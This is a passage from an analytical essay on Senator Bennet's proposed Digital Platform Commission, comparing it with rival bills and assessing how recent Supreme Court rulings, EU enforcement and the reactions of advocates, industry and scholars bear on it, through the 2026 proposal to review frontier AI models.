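The FTC had a budget of about $376 million in fiscal year 2022 to cover antitrust and consumer protection across the economy. Bennet's Commission would have started with about a quarter of that and reached $500 million by 2027, a third more than the FTC had in 2022. The FTC had roughly 1,100 staff, so at the same spending per employee, the Commission could have employed about 1,450 people on its 2027 budget. If Congress had provided the money, this would have been a large agency for one industry, but still small compared with a company like Meta, which took in $500 million in less than two days in 2022.

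Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, had proposed a cheaper alternative in February 2022. Her Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act would have created a bureau inside the FTC with a director and 500 employees, including technologists and constitutional lawyers. The bureau would have increased the FTC's staff by nearly half.

The two plans differ most in how much they leave to the regulator. Trahan wrote many duties into her bill, as the *Section-by-Section* summary from her office shows. Large platforms would have to report on the risks they create and what they do about them, and pay for an independent audit every year. Users could appeal when a platform removed their posts or closed their accounts. The FTC would fill in the details through rules and could require large platforms to offer a feed that did not use personal data. Bennet instead let the Commission decide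 whether to impose such duties.

Trahan's bureau would have inherited the FTC's investigators, legal experience and existing powers, so it could probably have started work sooner. An agency that oversees many industries may also be harder for any one of them to capture. But her bill covered safety and transparency and left out the data portability and merger provisions Bennet wanted. A bureau would also have to compete with the rest of the FTC for attention and money, which was one of Bennet's main objections to relying on existing agencies.

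Trahan's plan seems better for someone who mainly wants platforms to disclose more about content and algorithms. Bennet's makes more sense for someone who expects the problems to change and wants one body to handle both them and competition. But his plan requires much more trust in the commissioners, so their independence matters more.

### Independence after *Trump v. Slaughter*

Like the House bill, the Senate bill appears to have given commissioners no explicit protection from dismissal, since the summary from Senator Michael Bennet's office mentions none. The Communications Act does not explicitly protect the FCC's members either. In 2022 an agency without such a provision could still be independent, because courts had sometimes inferred protection for members of similar bodies. The Supreme Court had upheld explicit protection for FTC commissioners in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935.

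That argument is no longer available. President Trump dismissed the FTC's two Democratic commissioners in March 2025 without alleging misconduct, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 on 29 June 2026 that FTC commissioners' protection from removal violated the separation of powers, and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to dismiss those who exercise it. It counted writing binding rules, deciding cases in-house and suing in federal court as executive power, and Bennet's Commission would have done all three.

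The Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors on the same day because of that institution's distinct history, which a new platform regulator would lack. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the president can now probably remove members of dozens of commissions without cause.

Bennet's limit of three commissioners from one party would be weak protection in these conditions. It does not require the president to fill the other two seats, and three members are enough for a quorum under the House bill. A president could dismiss the minority members and leave the rest to run the Commission. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could still use quorum or supermajority rules to limit one party's control. If the Commission needed four members to act, at least one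 would have to come from outside the largest party, but the minority could then block action by staying away.

The ruling leaves much of Bennet's case intact. The FDA has expertise without independence, and a platform agency could still have specialist staff and write rules for the whole sector. But Bennet had good reason to want an independent body, since it would have overseen how platforms handle news and political speech. Any president could now use such a body to pressure platforms over both. Congress would also struggle to take that power back, because a president would probably veto the attempt.

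### Expertise and penalties in court

Two rulings from June 2024 would have weakened the Commission in other ways. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the Supreme Court held that judges must decide for themselves what an ambiguous statute means, instead of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading as they had before. They can still respect an agency's choices where Congress expressly left a matter to it.

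Under Bennet's bill, the Commission would define a "significant nationwide" impact through rulemaking, so courts would probably give its definition some leeway. The bill does not delegate the meaning of "significant engagement among users" in the same way. If the Commission stretched that phrase to cover Google Search, a judge would owe its interpretation no deference. The FCC lost its net neutrality rules this way in January 2025, when a federal appeals court relied on *Loper Bright* to strike them down. Courts still defer to agencies on facts, so the Commission's technical expertise would count for more in showing how an algorithm works than in arguing about what the statute allows.

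In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Jarkesy*, the Supreme Court held that the SEC could not impose civil penalties for fraud through its own judges, because the defendant had a right to a jury. Bennet's Commission would also set civil penalties, but his 2023 text does not make clear who would decide whether a platform had knowingly broken the law. A platform charged with deception, which resembles fraud, could probably insist on a jury trial before paying. The right to a jury is less certain for newer duties such as data portability, because they have no close equivalent in the common law. The Commission could still threaten a multibillion-dollar fine, but imposing it could take years.

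### Enforcement of similar duties in Europe

The EU's Digital Services Act is the closest working test of the duties Bennet envisaged. It has applied to the largest platforms since August 2023 and, unlike Bennet's bill, expressly covers search engines. The European Commission enforces it against these companies and can fine them up to 6% of global turnover. In 2024, less than four months after the Commission opened a case, TikTok agreed to withdraw a scheme that rewarded users for watching videos. Contested cases have taken much longer. The Commission began investigating X, formerly Twitter, in December 2023 and fined it €120 million two years later for misleading verification badges, an inadequate advertising archive and obstacles to researchers' access to data. In February 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok's design was addictive, citing features such as infinite scroll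 and autoplay. The specialised law let a regulator act on problems that Bennet thought American agencies could not reach, but the first fine came more than two years after the duties began to apply and concerned deceptive design and transparency rather than harm to children or the spread of disinformation.

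## How advocates, industry, scholars and Congress responded

Most of the public argument over Bennet's Senate bill came in the month after he introduced it, before Europe's law had produced any results. Both sides were predicting how a commission would behave. Their statements are good evidence of who wanted the agency and why, but not of whether it would have worked.

### The supporters and their reasons

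Most of the supporting statements come from one press release. Senator Michael Bennet's office chose the ten statements in it and published them on the day he introduced the bill.

Harold Feld, speaking for Public Knowledge, gave the clearest endorsement. He argued that a handful of companies dominate life online in ways outsiders cannot understand, and he wanted a full-time "cop on the beat" with the power to examine how they work. Public Knowledge added in its own statement that an independent commission would resist attempts by a president of either party to manipulate platforms for political advantage. That hope was reasonable in 2022, but *Trump v. Slaughter* has since removed most of its legal basis.

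Tom Wheeler was just as enthusiastic, but mainly about the bill's method. He praised its "agile regulatory model" and told Zahn that existing agencies rest on "industrial-age concepts". The model was largely his own, since he had co-written the 2020 paper that proposed the Code Council. The process might not have been very agile in practice, because a code would have taken at least seven months.

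Fiona Scott Morton, an economist at Yale, supported the bill because she expected it to "spur immediate competition" alongside antitrust enforcement. She pointed to the Commission's power to require data portability and interoperability. Her timing was optimistic, since the bill required the Commission only to decide whether to write such rules.

Mark MacCarthy of Georgetown University called the bill a "welcome step" towards putting oversight in one agency, which would supplement the antitrust and consumer protection authorities. He developed the argument in a 2023 book, saying that a single regulator should balance competition, privacy and free speech because they sometimes conflict (summarised in Lenhart and Ramzanali, *Annotated Bibliography*, 2026).

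Others gave the bill a more general welcome. Phil Weiser, Colorado's attorney general, thanked Bennet for "facilitating an important discussion" and called the bill an important step towards federal oversight, but did not defend any particular provision. Nancy Watzman of the Colorado Media Project welcomed "proposals such as" Bennet's. Scott Babwah Brennen of the University of North Carolina said such a commission could strengthen government and fund useful research. The Colorado Children's Campaign went further and supported creating the Commission because of platforms' effects on young people's mental health.

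Several of the bill's strongest supporters had already proposed something similar, including Feld, Wheeler, Wheeler's co-author Phil Verveer, and Scott Morton. Scott Morton had led the competition panel of the University of Chicago's Stigler Committee, which in 2019 recommended a "Digital Authority" that could require data portability and assist with merger reviews. Their endorsements show that Bennet had satisfied the people who developed the idea, but they are weak evidence of wider support.

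### Industry groups and company executives

NetChoice, a trade group whose members then included Meta and Google, opposed the bill the day it was introduced. It argued that the FTC, the Justice Department and other agencies already had plenty of resources, and that Congress should make better use of them. Its general counsel, Carl Szabo, said "setting up a Ministry of Truth wasn't enough for progressives".

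The phrase comes from George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, but Szabo was referring to a current dispute over the "disinformation governance board" that the Department of Homeland Security had announced about two weeks earlier. Zakrzewski reported that critics, mostly conservatives, thought the board could be used for censorship. The department replied that the board would focus on foreign targets, such as Russian disinformation and smugglers who mislead migrants. It suspended the board within days of Szabo's remark and abolished it that August. Bennet's Commission had no connection with the board, but the comparison was easy to make because his findings listed disinformation among the harms that platforms cause.

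Some executives sounded more open to a new regulator. At a privacy conference in April 2022, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said a dedicated commission would be better than asking legislatures to change laws "on a piecemeal basis". Mark Zuckerberg had told Welch in March 2021 that an agency could be helpful. Both spoke before Bennet's bill existed, so neither was endorsing its 15% penalties or its merger clause.

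### The First Amendment dispute

The free speech objection mainly concerned the Commission's power to require algorithms that are fair and free of harmful or deceptive "bias". Techdirt's *Everyone's Got Terrible Regulations For Internet Companies* (2022) argued that recommendations are opinions, so regulating them means regulating speech. It rejected Bennet's comparison with the FDA for this reason, and noted that even the FCC has narrow authority, tied to matters such as scarce radio spectrum. It also warned that a future Trump administration could use such a commission to impose its own idea of bias.

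MediaPost also expected constitutional problems, because the First Amendment protects distributing offensive speech as well as publishing it. It quoted Daphne Keller of Stanford Law School, who had written that laws on amplification would not be "automatically unconstitutional" but would face "major uphill battles". Keller was discussing such laws in general, not Bennet's bill. Oren Bracha and Frank Pasquale had argued more confidently in 2008 that regulating search engines would not violate the First Amendment.

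The critics differed in what they wanted from platforms. RealClearMarkets' *A Federal Digital Platform Commission Is a 'Cure' Worse Than the Disease* (2023) attacked the bill's later version because it listed expertise in disinformation as a qualification for the Code Council. The article also complained that platforms themselves censor too much, whereas Techdirt regarded their content decisions as protected speech.

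Feld answered that administrative procedure and First Amendment lawsuits would keep the Commission in check, Zakrzewski reported. This is a good answer for formal rules, because the Commission would have had to defend them in court.

It is a weaker answer to informal pressure, because an agency that can investigate a company or obstruct its mergers may get what it wants without issuing a rule. In July 2025, for example, the FCC approved Skydance's purchase of Paramount, the owner of CBS, after Skydance promised to appoint an ombudsman to hear complaints of bias at CBS. The FCC did not have to defend a rule about news coverage in court. The merger clause in Welch's House bill would have given the Commission similar leverage, and the weaker clause in Bennet's would have given it some.

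The Supreme Court addressed the main legal question in *Moody v. NetChoice* in July 2024. NetChoice and another trade group had challenged Florida and Texas laws that restricted how large platforms moderate content. The Court sent both cases back to the lower courts without a final ruling on either law. But the majority said that a platform engages in protected expression when it selects and orders other people's posts according to its own content standards, as Facebook does in its main feed, and that a state may not interfere with those choices just to achieve a better balance of views. The majority did not decide whether the same protection applies to feeds that respond only to what users do.

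*Moody* makes part of Bennet's plan much harder to defend. One of the Commission's purposes was to promote a "marketplace of ideas", but a rule that did so by changing how Facebook ranks political posts would rely on a justification the Court has rejected. Rules on data portability or access for blind users would probably be easier to defend.

The law on transparency requirements is less settled. In September 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required platforms to report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech and disinformation. Courts could strike down the public assessments of harmful content in Bennet's bill for the same reason, although a simple duty to publish terms of service is probably safer. A year later, the same court left most of California's limits on personalised feeds for minors in force, partly because NetChoice had not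 shown that such feeds generally express a platform's own message. The Commission might therefore have had more success with rules on addictive design than with rules on disinformation. Because the bill left the rules to the Commission, courts would probably have judged each one separately and kept the agency itself in place.

### Resources, and competitors as watchdogs

Marshall Van Alstyne, who studies information systems at Boston University, accepted the case for more oversight but doubted that a government agency could provide enough of it. He said in TechTarget's *Policymaker proposes commission to oversee digital platforms* that the industry would be better funded than nearly any publicly funded institution. He suggested that, alongside government oversight, companies be required to be transparent enough to watch one another, since competitors have the talent, the money and a motive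 to report misconduct.

Even with a budget of $500 million a year, the commission would have had fewer resources than the companies it regulated. But a regulator can be useful without matching a company's spending, because it has legal powers that companies lack, including the power to demand internal records. It mainly needs enough skilled staff to understand those records.

Competitors can help. Spotify complained to the European Commission in 2019 about Apple's rules for music apps, and the Commission fined Apple €1.8 billion in March 2024. Spotify knew the market and had a strong reason to pursue the case, but it still needed a regulator to investigate and impose the fine, which took five years.

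Van Alstyne's method works less well when rivals share a bad practice. If several video apps use autoplay to keep teenagers watching, none of them gains much by reporting the others. A competitor may also be unable to see harm that affects only another company's users. The method therefore suits Scott Morton's concerns about competition better than Bennet's concerns about mental health. It is compatible with the House bill, which would have let anyone file a complaint, including a competitor.

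### Innovation, costs and narrower alternatives

The most detailed economic criticism came from Thomas Lenard of the Technology Policy Institute, a think tank, in *The Federal Digital Platform Commission Would Be a Big Mistake* (RealClearPolicy, 2022). Lenard credited light regulation for America's lead in technology and noted that Europe had produced none of the great tech companies. As examples of regulatory failure in other industries, he cited the Civil Aeronautics Board, which kept air fares above competitive levels until deregulation, and the FCC, which delayed mobile telephony for years. He put the cost of the FCC's failures at tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars but gave no calculation.

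Europe was already behind when it adopted its main platform laws in 2022, so those laws cannot explain the gap. Differences in venture capital, language and market size may matter more. The history is better evidence than the comparison with Europe that regulators can do expensive damage, but the aviation example concerns control of fares, and Bennet's bill did not propose price controls for platforms.

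Lenard's most practical point was that the bill required no cost-benefit analysis of the Commission's rules or the Council's codes. In 2022, independent commissions were also exempt from the White House review that requires such analysis from most other agencies. President Trump extended that review to independent agencies in February 2025, which partly addresses Lenard's point but also gives the president another way to influence the rules.

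Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the FTC, told The Spectator to expect "policy ping pong" like the fight over net neutrality, but on every controversial internet issue. The FCC adopted net neutrality rules in 2015, repealed them in 2017 and restored them in 2024, as control of the commission changed. Bennet's Commission could easily have followed the same pattern, since the president's party would usually have held three of its five seats.

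Chilson also objected that the largest platforms would help write their own rules. His objection overstates the Code Council's power, because platforms would have had only a third of its seats and the Commission could have rejected its proposals.

Other critics wanted regulation without a new agency. Joel Thayer of the Digital Progress Institute preferred the Open App Markets Act, which would have given existing agencies specific rules for app stores. He also backed a Republican bill to send consumers' complaints about platforms to the FTC. The National Taxpayers Union objected more generally to adding federal bodies and staff.

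In response to the bill's announcement, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology think tank, supported more transparency but wanted it from every social media company, because small and new services can spread harmful content too (ITIF 2022). ITIF wrongly described the regulator as "exclusively focused on the largest platforms", since the Commission's general powers also covered ordinary platforms. But the bill exempted small businesses and reserved its main transparency rules for systemically important platforms, so much of ITIF's criticism still applies.

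### How little independent analysis there was

Few scholars seem to have studied the bill closely. Lenhart and Ramzanali's March 2026 bibliography describes more than 20 works that propose a digital regulator or analyse such proposals, but it describes none of them as a study devoted to Bennet's bill. Brookings, a Washington think tank, compared the bill with a rival Senate bill in August 2023, but Wheeler was a visiting fellow there and its press published MacCarthy's book. Most of the criticism came in opinion articles and short statements, many of them by groups that oppose new regulation on principle.

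Later work focuses on how to design such an agency. In 2025, Lenhart ran a workshop on two recurring problems: working efficiently with other agencies, and making quick decisions that depend on values as well as facts. Both problems apply to Bennet's plan, which required agencies to consult one another and gave the Commission seven unranked purposes. The same year, Public Knowledge published a new design for a Digital Platform Commission after consulting 25 specialists. The new design emphasized research more and had one agency cover both platforms and AI tools. This suggests that even the bill's main advocates thought the 2022 design needed more work.

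### No cosponsors and no committee action

Neither Bennet's Senate bill nor Welch's House bill had any cosponsors, and neither left committee. The House bill went to the Energy and Commerce, Ways and Means, and Small Business committees. When Welch introduced it, he said Congress had for too long taken a "hands-off approach to Big Tech", according to Vote Smart, but almost none of his colleagues publicly joined him.

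Zakrzewski had called the bill a long shot from the start. The Senate was split 50–50, so overcoming a filibuster would have required at least ten Republicans, and even those who disliked the platforms were reluctant to create a new regulator. The bill had no Democratic cosponsors, which suggests that it was not a priority for Bennet's own party either, though senators often support an idea without cosponsoring a bill that is unlikely to pass.

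### The 2023 version and the rival commission

Bennet reintroduced the bill on 18 May 2023, with Welch, by then a senator, as cosponsor. Two days earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told a Senate hearing that he supported a new agency for AI. Axios reported that the hearing had given the idea momentum, but still expected Republicans to resist it.

The 2023 version extended "algorithmic process" to systems that make decisions or generate content. Its definition of digital platforms also included services that offer mainly machine-generated content, which would probably have covered ChatGPT. But according to the *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023 Section-by-Section Summary* from Bennet's office, the test for systemic importance still required significant engagement among users. Because people mostly use chatbots alone, the Commission might not have been able to apply the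 stricter rules for the most important platforms to ChatGPT, though it could have regulated it under its general powers.

The bill would have required action to protect children, though the Commission could still have chosen not to act on the original six subjects. It would have had 180 days from the confirmation of its third member to establish an age-appropriate design code, including a list of banned features and data practices. It would also have had to start developing standards for age verification.

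In August 2024 a federal appeals court blocked part of California's code, one of Axios' two examples of such a code, on First Amendment grounds. The blocked part required companies to assess whether children might see harmful material. A federal code would have had to leave out that requirement, or the government would have needed a better defence of it. The 2023 bill made no more progress than the first. Its last recorded action was referral to the Senate Commerce Committee on the day it was introduced.

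In July 2023 Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Lindsey Graham, a Republican, introduced their own Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act. Their commission would have licensed the dominant platforms, a power Bennet's bill had left out. Graham's sponsorship showed that a new regulator could win support from at least one Republican senator. The US Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill. Bradley (2023), writing for the Chamber, called the Interstate Commerce Commission a failed model and warned that the new agency would police speech.

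In January 2024, Bennet, Welch, Warren and Graham wrote to the Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer (Office of Senator Peter Welch, *Sen. Welch Joins Sens. Bennet, Graham and Warren in Urging Congressional Leadership*, 2024). Schumer had been holding forums on AI, and the senators argued that it would be a mistake to "fixate on AI" and ignore the industry's wider harms. They asked for a new agency but did not choose between their two bills, so they left open whether the agency should license platforms. The AI policy plan that Schumer and three colleagues published that May did not call for a new regulator.

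### The revival in September 2026

Lenhart and Ramzanali list no version of the Digital Platform Commission Act after 2023, so Bennet and Welch apparently did not introduce one in 2025 or early 2026. They returned to the idea on 23 September 2026, when Bennet announced a proposal for an agency to regulate large technology companies and "prevent catastrophic AI risk", according to the headline of a news release carried by Targeted News Service. The agency would review frontier AI models (the most advanced ones) before release and could pause the release of any that lacked necessary safeguards. The maximum penalty remained 15% of a company's global revenue for the previous year.

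It is unclear whether this was a formally introduced bill. Keith (2026) described it in *Sens. Welch, Bennet Bill Would Create 'Digital FCC'* as legislation "reintroduced in the Senate", but in his headline Bennet called it a proposal that the two senators had released.

The power to review models in advance is a major change. The Commission proposed in 2022 could have written rules and punished violations, but companies would not have needed its approval to launch a product. The new agency would work less like the FCC and more like the FDA, which was the first precedent Bennet cited in 2022.

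The legal scholar Cass Sunstein called for something similar that month, a five-member AI commission. In *The AI Regulatory Commission* (2026), he preferred an independent body but thought Congress probably could no longer create one. He suggested that the president could instead publicly promise not to dismiss the commission's members without cause, though nobody could enforce the promise.

Congress was no more receptive than before. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills that month, while the White House chose a voluntary accord with the leading companies. Bennet can still press the idea from the Senate. He ran for governor of Colorado but lost the Democratic primary in June (Paul, 2026, *Phil Weiser overcomes big spending, name ID to beat Michael Bennet*) to Weiser, who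 had welcomed his bill in 2022.
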